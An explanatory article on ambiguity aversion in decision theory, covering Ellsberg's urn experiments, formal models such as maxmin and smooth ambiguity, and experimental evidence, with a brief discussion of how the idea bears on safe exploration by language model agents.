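# Ambiguity aversion in language model agents and its bearing on safe exploration

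## What is ambiguity aversion, and why does it matter for an agent that explores?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Someone who would bet on a fair coin, but would refuse the same bet on either side of a match between two teams they have never heard of, may well be ambiguity averse. Economists and psychologists have studied this preference since the 1960s, mostly with bets on coloured balls, because it conflicts with subjective expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, a rational agent assigns one probability to each event and picks the option with the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. Ambiguity aversion also matters in practice because a person or machine that must try unfamiliar actions to learn usually doesn't know the odds.

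The best-known demonstration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which asks readers to imagine two urns. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds 100 balls, but the person betting knows only that each is red or black. Someone draws a ball at random, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. Within either urn, people typically don't care which colour they bet on. But whether they are betting on red or on black, most prefer to draw from the urn whose mix they know.

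No single probability fits both choices:

- Preferring the known urn for red puts the chance of red in the unknown urn below 1/2, and preferring it for black puts the chance of black there below 1/2.
- Every ball in the unknown urn is red or black, so the two chances must sum to 1, and two numbers below 1/2 cannot.

A small minority prefers the unknown urn both times. They run into the same contradiction from the other side, with two chances above 1/2.

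Ambiguity aversion can do more than break ties between equally good options. Many of the people Ellsberg asked still preferred the known urn for a bet on red when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so they were willing to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in order to know what it was. When Ellsberg supposed that a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn had come out evenly split, people became less reluctant to draw from it, but they would still pay much less for that draw than for one from the known urn.

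A bettor who may choose which colour to bet on can turn unknown odds into known ones by flipping a fair coin to decide. Ellsberg mentioned this method in a footnote and designed his questions to rule it out. If a share *r* of the balls is red, the chance of winning is ½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*), which is 1/2 whatever *r* is. The bettor still doesn't know what the urn contains, but the bet now has known odds. Ambiguity therefore depends on the bet and on what the bettor knows and is free to do, and someone who can change the bet can sometimes remove the ambiguity.

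### The three-colour urn and the sure-thing principle

Ellsberg's other problem uses a single urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Again someone draws one ball, and there are four bets, each with a prize of $100.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
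| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People first choose between a bet on "red" and a bet on "black", then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Very often they choose "red" and then "black or yellow". Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, express the inconsistency between these choices as two inequalities. Choosing "red" over "black" implies that red is more probable than black. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies that black is more probable than red, because the chance of yellow is the same in both bets and cancels.

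The last column of the table suggests that, in both pairs, people choose the bet whose chance of winning they can state. That bet also has the higher minimum chance of winning, at 1/3 against 0 in the first pair and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second. Maxmin expected utility builds on this comparison, and is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Comparing only the worst possible payoffs would give no reason to prefer either bet, because all four bets can pay nothing.

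These choices break the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage put at the centre of his 1954 axioms for rational choice. Savage gave the example of a businessman considering buying a property just before an election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage left this as a loose idea and used it to motivate more than one of his formal axioms, although nearly all decision theorists now equate it with the one called P2. The choices above violate P2, which says that when two options pay the same if some event happens, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them.

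Here the event is yellow. "Red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so anyone who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Most people switch instead, because adding yellow to black completes the group of 60 and makes an unknown chance known, whereas adding yellow to red makes a known chance unknown.

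Ellsberg wrote a dialogue about whether the switch is a mistake. In it, a defender of Savage's axioms complains that one's best estimate of the odds already takes the bad possibilities into account, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. The reply is that a best estimate may rest on very little evidence. Someone who knows this about their own estimate could sensibly prefer an action whose average payoff hardly depends on whether the estimate is right, provided the action's expected payoff under that estimate is only slightly lower than the alternative's. The two sides disagree about whether confidence in an estimate is a reason for action in addition to the estimate itself. On the standard theory it isn't. Ellsberg said that neither his own side's rationale nor the counterarguments were uniquely compelling.

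Ellsberg did show that people often stand by these choices after reflection. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms or said they would. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and Savage still wished to break them after thinking it over, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. This evidence was informal. It came from hypothetical questions put to sophisticated people, so we can infer little from it about how strong the attitude is in everyone else. Later experiments had more mixed results. Binmore and colleagues expected to find ambiguity aversion but found it only as a secondary effect, and most of their data were closer to what we would see if people treated the unknown colours as equally likely. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed 154 people's choices among investments with partly unknown odds. The best-fitting model had mild ambiguity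 aversion on average, but individuals differed widely.

### Risk, ambiguity and unclear wording

Knight (1921) distinguished between known and unknown odds forty years before Ellsberg's urns. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, either by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can treat the breakage as a fixed cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases with no known distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Economists now often call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

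Knight drew the distinction but did not expect it to matter for a single bet. In his own urn example, one man knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Knight thought that if the first man had to bet, he would have to act as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg came across this passage long after he had begun asking people about urns, and saw that their answers contradicted it. The claim that the distinction changes what people choose, even in a single bet, therefore comes from Ellsberg.

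Ellsberg also described ambiguity more broadly, as "a quality depending on the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". A person can have plenty of information and still face ambiguity if the sources are poor or contradict each other. Ambiguity also comes in degrees. In the three-colour urn, people are only partly ignorant because they know that a third of the balls are red.

Risk aversion is different from ambiguity aversion. It means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with known odds and the same or a higher average payoff, such as taking $45 in cash over a fair coin flip for $100. A person can enjoy roulette, where the odds are known, and still dislike betting on an urn whose mix is unknown. Risk aversion cannot explain the urn choices. As Binmore and colleagues note, when a bet can only be won or lost, one can set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, so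 the average utility of the bet is just the chance of winning. Bettors who follow the standard theory will therefore rank such bets in the same order, however risk-averse they are. The unknown urn is also no riskier on a single draw. If all 101 possible mixes are equally likely, the chance of red averages exactly 1/2, and the two payoffs are the same as for the known urn.

Engineers often call a language model's prompt ambiguous when its wording has more than one meaning, which is easy to confuse with the decision theorist's sense of ambiguity. For example, an instruction to "clean up the project folder" doesn't specify whether to delete old log files, but the person who wrote it can clarify this by answering a question. Ambiguity in the decision theorist's sense can remain even when the request is perfectly clear. "Delete these six files with this tool" has one meaning, but the agent may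 still have no idea how likely the tool is to delete something else as well.

### An unfamiliar command

A language model is a program that produces text. A language model agent uses one to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, and sees the results before acting again. Such an agent constantly has to act without knowing the odds of each outcome. It explores when it takes an action partly to learn what that action does.

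Suppose an agent has to convert ten batches of a company's records to a new format. It can use a script it has run many times, which takes four hours on half of its runs and eight hours on the other half, with no way to predict which. Or it can use an undocumented conversion command that it has never run. The command takes either four hours every time or eight hours every time, and the agent has no evidence about which.

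For a single batch, this choice is the same as the one between Ellsberg's two urns. Each option takes either four or eight hours, and an evenhanded estimate makes the two times equally likely. An ambiguity-averse agent picks the script, and for one batch it loses no time on average.

Over ten batches the calculation changes, because the first run shows whether the command is fast or slow. If it is fast, the agent keeps using it and finishes in 40 hours. If it is slow, the agent returns to the script for the other nine batches and needs 8 + 9 × 6 = 62 hours on average. If both are equally likely, the expected total is 51 hours, compared with 60 for an agent that always uses the script. Trying the command adds two hours on average if it is slow and saves twenty if it is fast. An agent that avoids the command on every batch because the odds are unknown never learns whether it is fast, so the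 odds stay unknown.

The choice changes if the command might overwrite the company's only copy of the records rather than just run slowly. Later batches couldn't make up for that loss, so sticking to the script looks wise. Safe exploration means learning about an environment without causing severe or irreversible harm in the process. Here the agent can easily do that by copying a few files to a separate folder and running the command there. It still learns what the command does, and the worst outcome is a few spoiled copies. Refusing to run the command would also protect the records, but the agent would learn nothing about what it does.

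Ambiguity aversion alone does not distinguish these two situations, because it depends on how much the agent knows about the odds, and a harmless command can have unknown odds while a destructive one has well-known odds. Ellsberg made a similar point about people. He wrote that a cautious rule of this kind will tend to favour current practice over innovation, "even perhaps at high risk", because the dangers of a familiar routine look like known ones. He added that this confidence may be mistaken and rest on ignoring some treacherous possibility. An agent's trusted script, for example, could have a rare fault that no run has yet triggered.

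Ambiguity aversion may therefore prevent accidents by keeping an exploring agent away from actions whose effects nobody has checked, but it may also prevent learning, including learning that would make the agent safer next time. Other people may be able to exploit it too. The bettors who chose 49 red balls in a hundred over an unknown mix accepted slightly worse odds to have a stated number, so whoever supplies the numbers can influence the choice. A software vendor could publish a failure rate for the tool it wants agents to use, and an attacker could cast doubt on the safer alternative. How far any of this applies to language model agents depends on whether they are ambiguity averse at all, and on whether a preference in hypothetical bets carries over to commands on a real machine.

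## How do formal theories describe an ambiguity-averse agent?

No single probability fits the choices people make between Ellsberg's urns, so economists have proposed other rules for valuing a bet. Most of these rules let an agent entertain several probabilities at once, and they differ in how the agent gets from those probabilities to a choice. The benchmark for all of them is subjective expected utility, in which the value of an option *f* is

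V(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)), added up over every state *s*.

A state *s* is one way the uncertainty could turn out, such as a black ball coming out of the urn. The agent's probability for *s* is *p*(*s*), the option pays *f*(*s*) if that state occurs, and *u* gives the utility of that payment. As before, winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, so an urn bet is worth the agent's probability of winning it.

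The three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. An agent that gives black a probability of 0.3 values a bet on "red" at 0.333 and a bet on "black" at 0.3, so it bets on red. It must then give yellow a probability of 0.367, so it values "red or yellow" at 0.7 and "black or yellow" at 0.667. It therefore chooses "red or yellow" in the second bet, whereas Ellsberg's respondents typically chose "red" and then "black or yellow".

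### Planning for the worst odds

Under maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set of priors *C*, containing every probability distribution it treats as possible, and it judges each option by the prior that is worst for that option:

V(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) shows that this rule reproduces Ellsberg's pattern on the three-colour urn if every prior gives red a probability of 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the priors. If utility equals the number of dollars won, the lowest expected values are $33.33 for "red", $0 for "black", $33.33 for "red or yellow" and $66.67 for "black or yellow".

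The agent avoids the contradiction because it uses different odds for different bets. It values "black" as if the urn held no black balls, and "red or yellow" as if it held 60 black balls. A narrower set gives the same two choices as long as it keeps red at 1/3 and lets black range from below 1/3 to above it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which patterns of choice correspond to this rule. Two of their axioms do most of the work, and both concern mixing options by a coin flip after the ball is drawn:

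- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the example, "black" and "yellow" are each worth 0. A bet that pays on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails wins with a chance of 1/3 whatever the urn contains.
- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing both options with the same sure outcome never changes which one the agent prefers. A sure outcome can't make up for a bad draw in the way that a bet on yellow makes up for a bet on black.

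Together with ordinary requirements such as transitivity, these axioms hold exactly when the agent chooses as if it were applying the maxmin rule to some utility function and some set of priors. The theorem derives this set from the agent's choices and doesn't require the agent to have a list of probabilities in its head or code.

Planning for the worst case can look extreme, and Ellsberg had already suggested a milder rule in 1961. His agent takes a weighted average of an option's value under its best estimate and the option's lowest value over the set. The weight on the best estimate, ρ, represents the agent's confidence in it. With ρ = 0.75 and a best estimate that splits the 60 balls evenly, "black" is worth 0.25 and "red or yellow" 0.583, while the two bets with known odds keep their values of 0.333 and 0.667. The agent makes the same choices as before, but by smaller margins. Machina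 and Siniscalchi point out that this is still a maxmin rule, but over a smaller set, in which the probability of black here ranges from 1/4 to 5/12.

Another common variant, alpha-maxmin, also looks at the best case:

V(*f*) = α × (lowest expected utility over *C*) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over *C*).

Suppose a bet on an unknown urn has a chance of winning between 0.25 and 0.75, and α, the weight on the worst case, is 0.7. The bet is worth 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 for a bet on the known urn. An agent with α = 1 follows plain maxmin, one with α = 0 plans for the best case, and one with α = 1/2 values the two urns equally. Dembo and colleagues fitted this rule to people's investment choices and found that the best-fitting α was usually just above 1/2.

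Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, gets similar results without a set of priors. The agent gives each event a single weight, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do. In Machina and Siniscalchi's example, black and yellow each have a weight of 1/6, but "black or yellow" has 2/3, which is 1/3 more than their sum. The difference reflects the agent's doubt about how the 60 balls divide. When a bet has only one prize, its value is the weight of the event that wins it. Red has a weight of 1/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/2, so the agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". This agent therefore also makes Ellsberg's choices.

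### Averaging over the possible urns

A maxmin agent ignores how plausible the worst case is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, instead let the agent put probabilities on the priors themselves:

V(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(expected utility of *f* under *p*), added up over every prior *p*.

Here μ(*p*) is the probability the agent assigns to *p* being the right prior, and the function φ transforms each expected utility before the agent averages them. If φ is a straight line, the agent behaves exactly as subjective expected utility predicts. If φ flattens out as it rises, like a square root, an expected utility below the mean lowers the average by more than one equally far above the mean raises it, so the agent prefers options whose chances don't depend on which prior is right.

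Suppose the unknown urn is either 25% or 75% red, with equal probability, and φ is the square root. A bet on red from this urn is worth ½ × √0.25 + ½ × √0.75 = 0.683, and a bet on the known urn is worth √0.5 = 0.707. Squaring 0.683 converts it back into a chance of about 0.467. This is the agent's matching probability, the known chance of winning that it finds as good as the ambiguous bet. The agent would give up a little over three percentage points of winning chance to know the odds.

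The same function also produces ambiguity-averse preferences for the three-colour urn. Machina and Siniscalchi assume that the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and calculate values of 0.577 for a bet on "red", 0.408 for "black", 0.789 for "red or yellow" and 0.816 for "black or yellow".

In an early draft of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate the attitude with a manager who consults several experts. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but trust that figure much less than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so want to be more cautious. In the model, ambiguity aversion is this extra caution, a stronger dislike of gambling on which prior is right than of gambling at known odds.

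Maxmin is the limiting case as ambiguity aversion grows. With φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*kx*) in place of the square root, a larger *k* means more aversion. For the urn that is 25% or 75% red, the matching probability is 0.469 at *k* = 1, 0.319 at *k* = 10 and 0.257 at *k* = 100, and it approaches the worst case, 0.25, as *k* grows.

Except in that limit, the two rules differ most when the stakes are small. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the ball from this urn is red. A maxmin agent will buy the ticket only for less than 25 cents and sell one only for more than 75 cents. Between those prices it does neither, even if the prize is cut to a thousandth of a cent and the prices shrink in proportion. A smooth agent that already has some money will buy a small enough fraction of a ticket at any price below 50 cents per ticket, because φ is nearly straight over small changes. An agent's willingness to try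 something unfamiliar at tiny stakes is therefore evidence about which rule describes it.

### Charging for distance from a trusted model

Variational preferences, from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, soften the worst case in another way:

V(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p*, of [Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) + *c*(*p*)].

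One can picture an adversary who chooses the odds to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty *c*(*p*) for choosing the prior *p*. The penalty is zero for the most credible priors and rises for less credible ones. If it is zero for every prior in a set and infinite for all others, the rule becomes maxmin.

Multiplier preferences are the special case *c*(*p*) = θ × *R*(*p*, *p\**), where *p\** is a reference model that the agent partly trusts. *R* is the relative entropy, Σ *p*(*s*) × ln(*p*(*s*) / *p\**(*s*)), which measures how far *p* is from *p\**. A large θ heavily penalizes departures from the reference model, so the agent behaves almost as though the model were true.

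Suppose the urn is either 25% or 75% red, *p\** makes the two compositions equally likely, and θ is 0.25. The adversary then raises the probability of the bad composition from 0.5 to 0.88, which lowers the chance of winning to 0.31. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.08 gives the bet a value of 0.39. At θ = 1 the bet is worth 0.47. The smooth model gives the same values for φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*kx*) with *k* = 1/θ, although its agent takes an average instead of imagining an adversary.

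Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought multiplier preferences into economics from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is slightly wrong. Strzalecki later gave axioms for these preferences and showed how to measure their parameters from observed choices. An agent with a list of possible models can doubt how likely each one is, or doubt that any of them is quite right. In a more recent paper, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent argue that the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki describe the first kind of doubt, while engineers worry about the second. They propose penalties that cover both.

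In the calculation above, the agent doubts only which composition the unknown urn has, so it still values the known urn at 0.50. An agent that applies the same penalty, with θ = 0.25, to the draw itself would doubt even a stated 50:50 mix. It would therefore value the known urn at 0.17 and have no special preference for options with stated odds.

### Declining to rank

All the rules so far give every option a value, so the agent can always compare two options. Bewley drops this assumption in *Knightian Decision Theory*. The agent prefers *f* to *g* only if *f* has the higher expected utility under every prior in its set. If the ranking differs between priors, the agent has no preference. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

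On the three-colour urn, "red" is better than "black" if there are fewer than 30 black balls and worse if there are more, so a Bewley agent can't rank them. It keeps whichever ticket it already holds, whereas a maxmin agent would swap "black" for "red". Both agents keep "red" if they start with it, which is a good reason to vary the starting ticket when testing for ambiguity aversion.

Bewley's rule and maxmin can also describe the same agent. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives axioms under which both rules use the same set of priors. Bewley's rule ranks two options only when every prior agrees on the ranking, and maxmin ranks the remaining pairs when the agent has to choose.

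The table below compares the rules on one bet, which wins if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. The urn is either 25% or 75% red, but the rules that use a set also allow any share in between. Under the settings used here, every rule in the table values the known urn at 0.50.

| Rule | Assumption | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | both compositions equally likely | 0.50 |
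| Smooth | equally likely, square root | 0.467 |
| Alpha-maxmin | α = 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Multiplier | equally likely in the reference model, θ = 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Maxmin | worst case only | 0.25 |
| Bewley | every prior must agree | none; can't rank the bet against known chances from 0.25 to 0.75 |

### How much ambiguity, and how much aversion?

An agent might avoid the unknown urn because it thinks the mix of colors could be almost anything, or because it has a fairly narrow range of mixes in mind but gives the bad ones heavy weight. The first reason concerns how much ambiguity the agent perceives, and the second concerns its attitude to that ambiguity. The theories differ in how well they separate the two.

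The maxmin model mostly doesn't separate what an agent believes from how much it dislikes ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that if one agent has a larger set of priors than another, it may have less information, a stronger dislike of ambiguity, or both. One could insist that the set contains only what the agent believes, but then every agent has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity, and the model can't represent one as more averse than another.

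Alpha-maxmin represents ambiguity by *C* and attitude by α, but Machina and Siniscalchi give an example in which choices cannot separate the two. On the three-colour urn, an agent with α = 2/3 and a probability range for black of 0 to 2/3 makes the same choices as a plain maxmin agent with a range of 2/9 to 4/9. Both value a bet on "black" at 2/9 and a bet on "red or yellow" at 5/9. The same happens with two colours. A matching probability of 0.40 could come from α = 0.7 and a range of 0.25 to 0.75, from α = 0.6 and a range of 0 to 1, or from α = 1 and a range of 0.40 to 0.60, and no other bet on that urn would distinguish them.

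New information can sometimes distinguish agents that valued a bet equally. Suppose the experimenter announces that the urn is between 25% and 75% red, and all three agents believe it. The agent that had considered every mix possible now values the bet at 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45. The agent with α = 0.7 already believed this, so its value stays at 0.40.

In theory, the smooth model most cleanly separates the agent's beliefs, μ, from its tastes, φ. In the variational model, Maccheroni and colleagues assign attitude to risk to *u* and attitude to ambiguity to *c*. Measuring μ and φ is harder than defining them. The most direct method is to offer bets on which prior is right. An experimenter can settle such a bet about an urn by counting the balls, but outside the laboratory nobody may ever find out which prior was right. Dembo and colleagues add that the strength of ambiguity aversion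 and the scale of utility enter the smooth model only as a product, so choices can't separate them unless the analyst fixes one first.

Theorists still disagree about how serious this is. In 2010, Larry Epstein challenged the separation with thought experiments, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* argues in reply that the model handles them naturally. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, have since derived the model from preferences over ordinary bets alone, and they study the case in which the agent believes data could eventually reveal the true probabilities.

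The distinction matters in practice when interpreting an agent's behaviour. If a language model agent keeps declining to run an undocumented command, it may think the command could do almost anything, in which case a page of documentation may change its mind. It may instead expect a narrow range of outcomes but weigh the worst ones heavily, and then documentation will make little difference unless it rules those out. A single refusal is consistent with both explanations, and an engineer who responds by making the agent bolder might make it reckless with commands that really are unpredictable.

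It may also be a mistake to read choosing the known urn as a preference. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) offered people a 49% chance of winning on a known urn, or a bet on either green or yellow from an unknown one. Some participants could also have the experimenter flip a coin to decide between green and yellow. That option wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so an agent that fits any of the theories above would not choose the 49% bet. Yet 20 of 54 participants chose it, as did 13 of 56 in a group that had first watched videos about the coin option. Their choice probably wasn't ambiguity aversion in any of its formal versions, and some of them may have misunderstood the bet.

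### Machina's objection

Mark Machina challenged the theories with bets that have more than two possible payoffs. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) starts from one of his examples, in which a box holds 50 balls that are red or blue and 50 that are green or purple. The bettor is told nothing more about the colors.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
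| A | $100 | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $100 | $100 | $200 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $200 | $100 |

It seems natural for someone who dislikes ambiguity to prefer B to A and C to D, and experiments have found this pattern. B depends only on the split between green and purple, and C only on the split between red and blue, while A and D depend on both splits.

Maxmin can't produce this pattern. Let *b* and *g* be the chances of blue and green, each anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and let utility equal the payoff in dollars. A's expected payoff is 50 + 100*b* + 100*g*, and B's is 50 + 200*g*. All four bets have a minimum expected payoff of $50, so the agent is indifferent among them. Narrowing the set of probabilities doesn't produce the pattern either, as long as the agent treats the two halves of the box alike, because *b* + *g* can never fall below twice the lowest value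 of *g*, so A's minimum is never below B's. *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) shows that Machina's examples also count against the Choquet, variational, alpha-maxmin and smooth models.

Akita and Nakamura propose an agent that can shrink its set of priors by thinking harder, which takes effort. With B or C, it only has to think about one half of the box, so it can prefer them to A and D while still making Ellsberg's choices.

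Machina and Siniscalchi show that the maxmin, Choquet, smooth and variational rules also cannot describe an agent that is wary of unknown odds only when it stands to lose something. In their example, the agent draws a ball from one of two urns. Each urn holds two balls, one of which is either black or white, with unknown odds. In the first urn, the agent loses 3 units of utility if it draws that ball and it is black, loses 1 if it is white, and gains 2 if it draws the other ball. In the second, it gains 1 if that ball is black, gains 3 if it is white, and loses 2 if it draws the other ball. In both urns the average payoff is −0.5 if the uncertain ball is black and +0.5 if it is white. All four rules must therefore value the urns equally, although the unknown odds apply to a loss in the first urn and a gain in the second.

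## How ambiguity-averse are people, and why?

Slightly more than half of people are ambiguity averse when they choose between urns like Ellsberg's. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) reports this average, which Oechssler and Roomets found across 39 experiments. Most such experiments offer a moderate chance of winning a prize, and the figure doesn't hold for other kinds of bet. The experiments that Trautmann and van de Kuilen surveyed in *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015) often found that people preferred the unknown odds (ambiguity seeking) when a gain was unlikely or they stood to lose money.

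In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested this pattern with a single method on more than 500 people, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. Participants started with €20 and chose between drawing a chip from a bag with a known mix of colours and drawing from one with an unknown mix. The chip's colour determined whether they won or lost money. If every colour is treated as equally likely, the estimated chance of drawing a particular one is 50% with two possible colours and 10% with ten.

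| Bet | Usual finding in earlier experiments | Kocher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | averse | averse |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | seeking | neutral or seeking |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | seeking | neutral or seeking |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | averse | neutral or seeking |

They also tried bets that could either win or lose €10, and again found no general ambiguity aversion. The evidence on unlikely losses conflicts. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used bets on stock indices instead of coloured chips and found aversion for unlikely losses.

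Part of the pattern may come from how people handle likelihoods in general. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* measured people's matching probabilities, the known chances they found as good as various ambiguous bets. It found both ambiguity aversion and "a-insensitivity", a tendency to treat every uncertain event as closer to fifty-fifty than it is. If someone's matching probability is 0.1 + 0.7 × *p*, where *p* is the evenhanded estimate, a 10% chance feels like 17%, a 50% chance like 45% and a 90% chance like 73%. This person likes ambiguity when a gain is unlikely and dislikes it when a gain is likely. For losses the preferences reverse, because someone who feels a 10% chance of losing as 17% would rather take the known odds. This one formula therefore produces all four of the usual findings, whereas an agent that always plans for the worst odds would be averse in all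 four cases.

In the same study, people with more a-insensitivity were less likely to own stocks or a private business, while ambiguity aversion was only weakly related to owning stocks.

### Stricter tests find less aversion

Even for moderate chances of a gain, the amount of aversion depends on how it is measured. Binmore and colleagues used decks of cards with a known share of red cards and an unknown mix of black and white ones. They varied the share of red to find two switching points for each person. One was the share at which the person valued bets on "red" and "black" equally, and the other was the share at which they valued bets on "black or white" and "red or white" equally.

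Someone who treats black and white as equally likely has both switching points at one third. An ambiguity-averse person still prefers "red" to "black" when slightly less than a third of the cards are red, and still prefers "black or white" when slightly more than a third are. Each pair of switching points fell into one of 64 cells, based on the person's answers. About a third of all observations were in the four cells around one third, compared with the sixteenth expected from random answers.

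In one version of the experiment, 73% of observations would count as ambiguity averse if judged only by the switching point between "red" and "black", slightly more than the 60–70% that other experiments commonly report. Only 48% would count as averse if judged by the other switching point alone. An experiment with a single question can therefore overstate how many people are reliably averse.

In the model that best fitted these data, people treat the unknown colours as equally likely by default, but go against that baseline preference to give an ambiguity-averse answer 20% of the time and an ambiguity-seeking one 10% of the time. The evidence that these two rates differ was modest, since a statistical test rejected equal rates at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

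Dembo and colleagues asked more broadly whether people's choices fit expected utility worse when the odds are unknown. They reanalysed the choices of 154 people in a portfolio experiment that Ahn and others published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, participants divided a budget among three assets whose prices changed from round to round. Each asset paid off in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to two thirds. Dembo and colleagues scored each person by the share of the budget that would be left after cutting it just enough to remove every conflict between that person's choices and expected utility, so a score of 1 means a perfect fit.

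Scores for expected utility were about the same as in a matching experiment where 168 people knew that each of the three states had a one-third chance. But choices departed from the theory in different ways in the two experiments, so the similar scores don't show that people ignore ambiguity. With unknown odds, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility, and up to 68.2% did under theories that allow several priors. More flexible theories improved the fit much less when the odds were known. With unknown odds, alpha-maxmin, which weighs the worst case against the best, gave a better fit for 42.9% of people, and a theory that treats the three states as equally likely gave a better fit for 44.8%.

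The method of payment can also lower the estimates. Many experiments ask several questions and pay for one at random. A participant can then hedge by betting on black in one question and white in another, which in effect flips a coin between them. Dembo and colleagues cite an Ellsberg experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which this payment method roughly halved the measured aversion. They argue that the 2014 portfolio experiment left little room for hedging because it showed 50 different budgets one at a time. Binmore and colleagues removed the easiest way to hedge in one version of their card experiment and still found little aversion.

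### Does the known urn make the unknown one look worse?

Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed the comparative ignorance hypothesis in 1995, which is that people dislike an ambiguous bet mainly when a comparison makes them feel ignorant. Researchers can test it by asking some people to value the unknown urn by itself and others to value it next to the known one. Binmore and colleagues reviewed studies, including Fox and Tversky's, and report that aversion is stronger when people see both options.

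The hypothesis also applies outside the laboratory, where neither option has stated odds. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) describes a study in which Fox and Tversky offered bets on the future temperature in a familiar city and in an unfamiliar one with a similar climate. In earlier work, Heath and Tversky had people choose between betting on an event and betting on a chance device that they thought equally likely to win. Their choice depended on how much they felt they knew about the subject. A dislike of unknown odds alone would not predict this, because the event never has stated odds.

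If feeling ignorant contributes to ambiguity aversion, experience should weaken it. In *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity* (Ert and Trautmann, 2014), people sampled outcomes before choosing, and the usual preference for known odds reversed. So a one-off choice described in words may be a poor guide to what people do when they can try an option first.

### Trouble with chances in two stages

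Another explanation is that people have difficulty combining probabilities. Suppose someone picks a number from 0 to 100, each equally likely, and puts that many red balls in an urn of 100 balls. A bet on drawing red from this urn is a compound lottery in which every step has known odds. The overall chance of red is 1/2, so the bet is as good as one on an urn known to be half red. Someone who treats the two bets as equal has "reduced" the compound lottery.

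In 2007, Yoram Halevy asked people to value bets on four urns. One had known odds, one had unknown odds, and the other two involved compound lotteries, in which one chance event sets the odds of another. According to Chen's summary, people who were neutral towards ambiguity could generally reduce the compound lotteries to a single set of odds, while people sensitive to ambiguity almost always failed to. The unknown urn and the compound lotteries lowered people's valuations by similar amounts. Much apparent ambiguity aversion could therefore be a reaction to multiple stages of chance rather than to unknown odds.

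Researchers disagree about how strong the link is. Kuzmics and colleagues point to a 2015 experiment by Abdellaoui and others that found a much weaker association. They also regard a failure to reduce compound lotteries as a mathematical mistake. But it could instead be a preference, since some people may dislike not knowing which urn they will face even when they know the odds of each.

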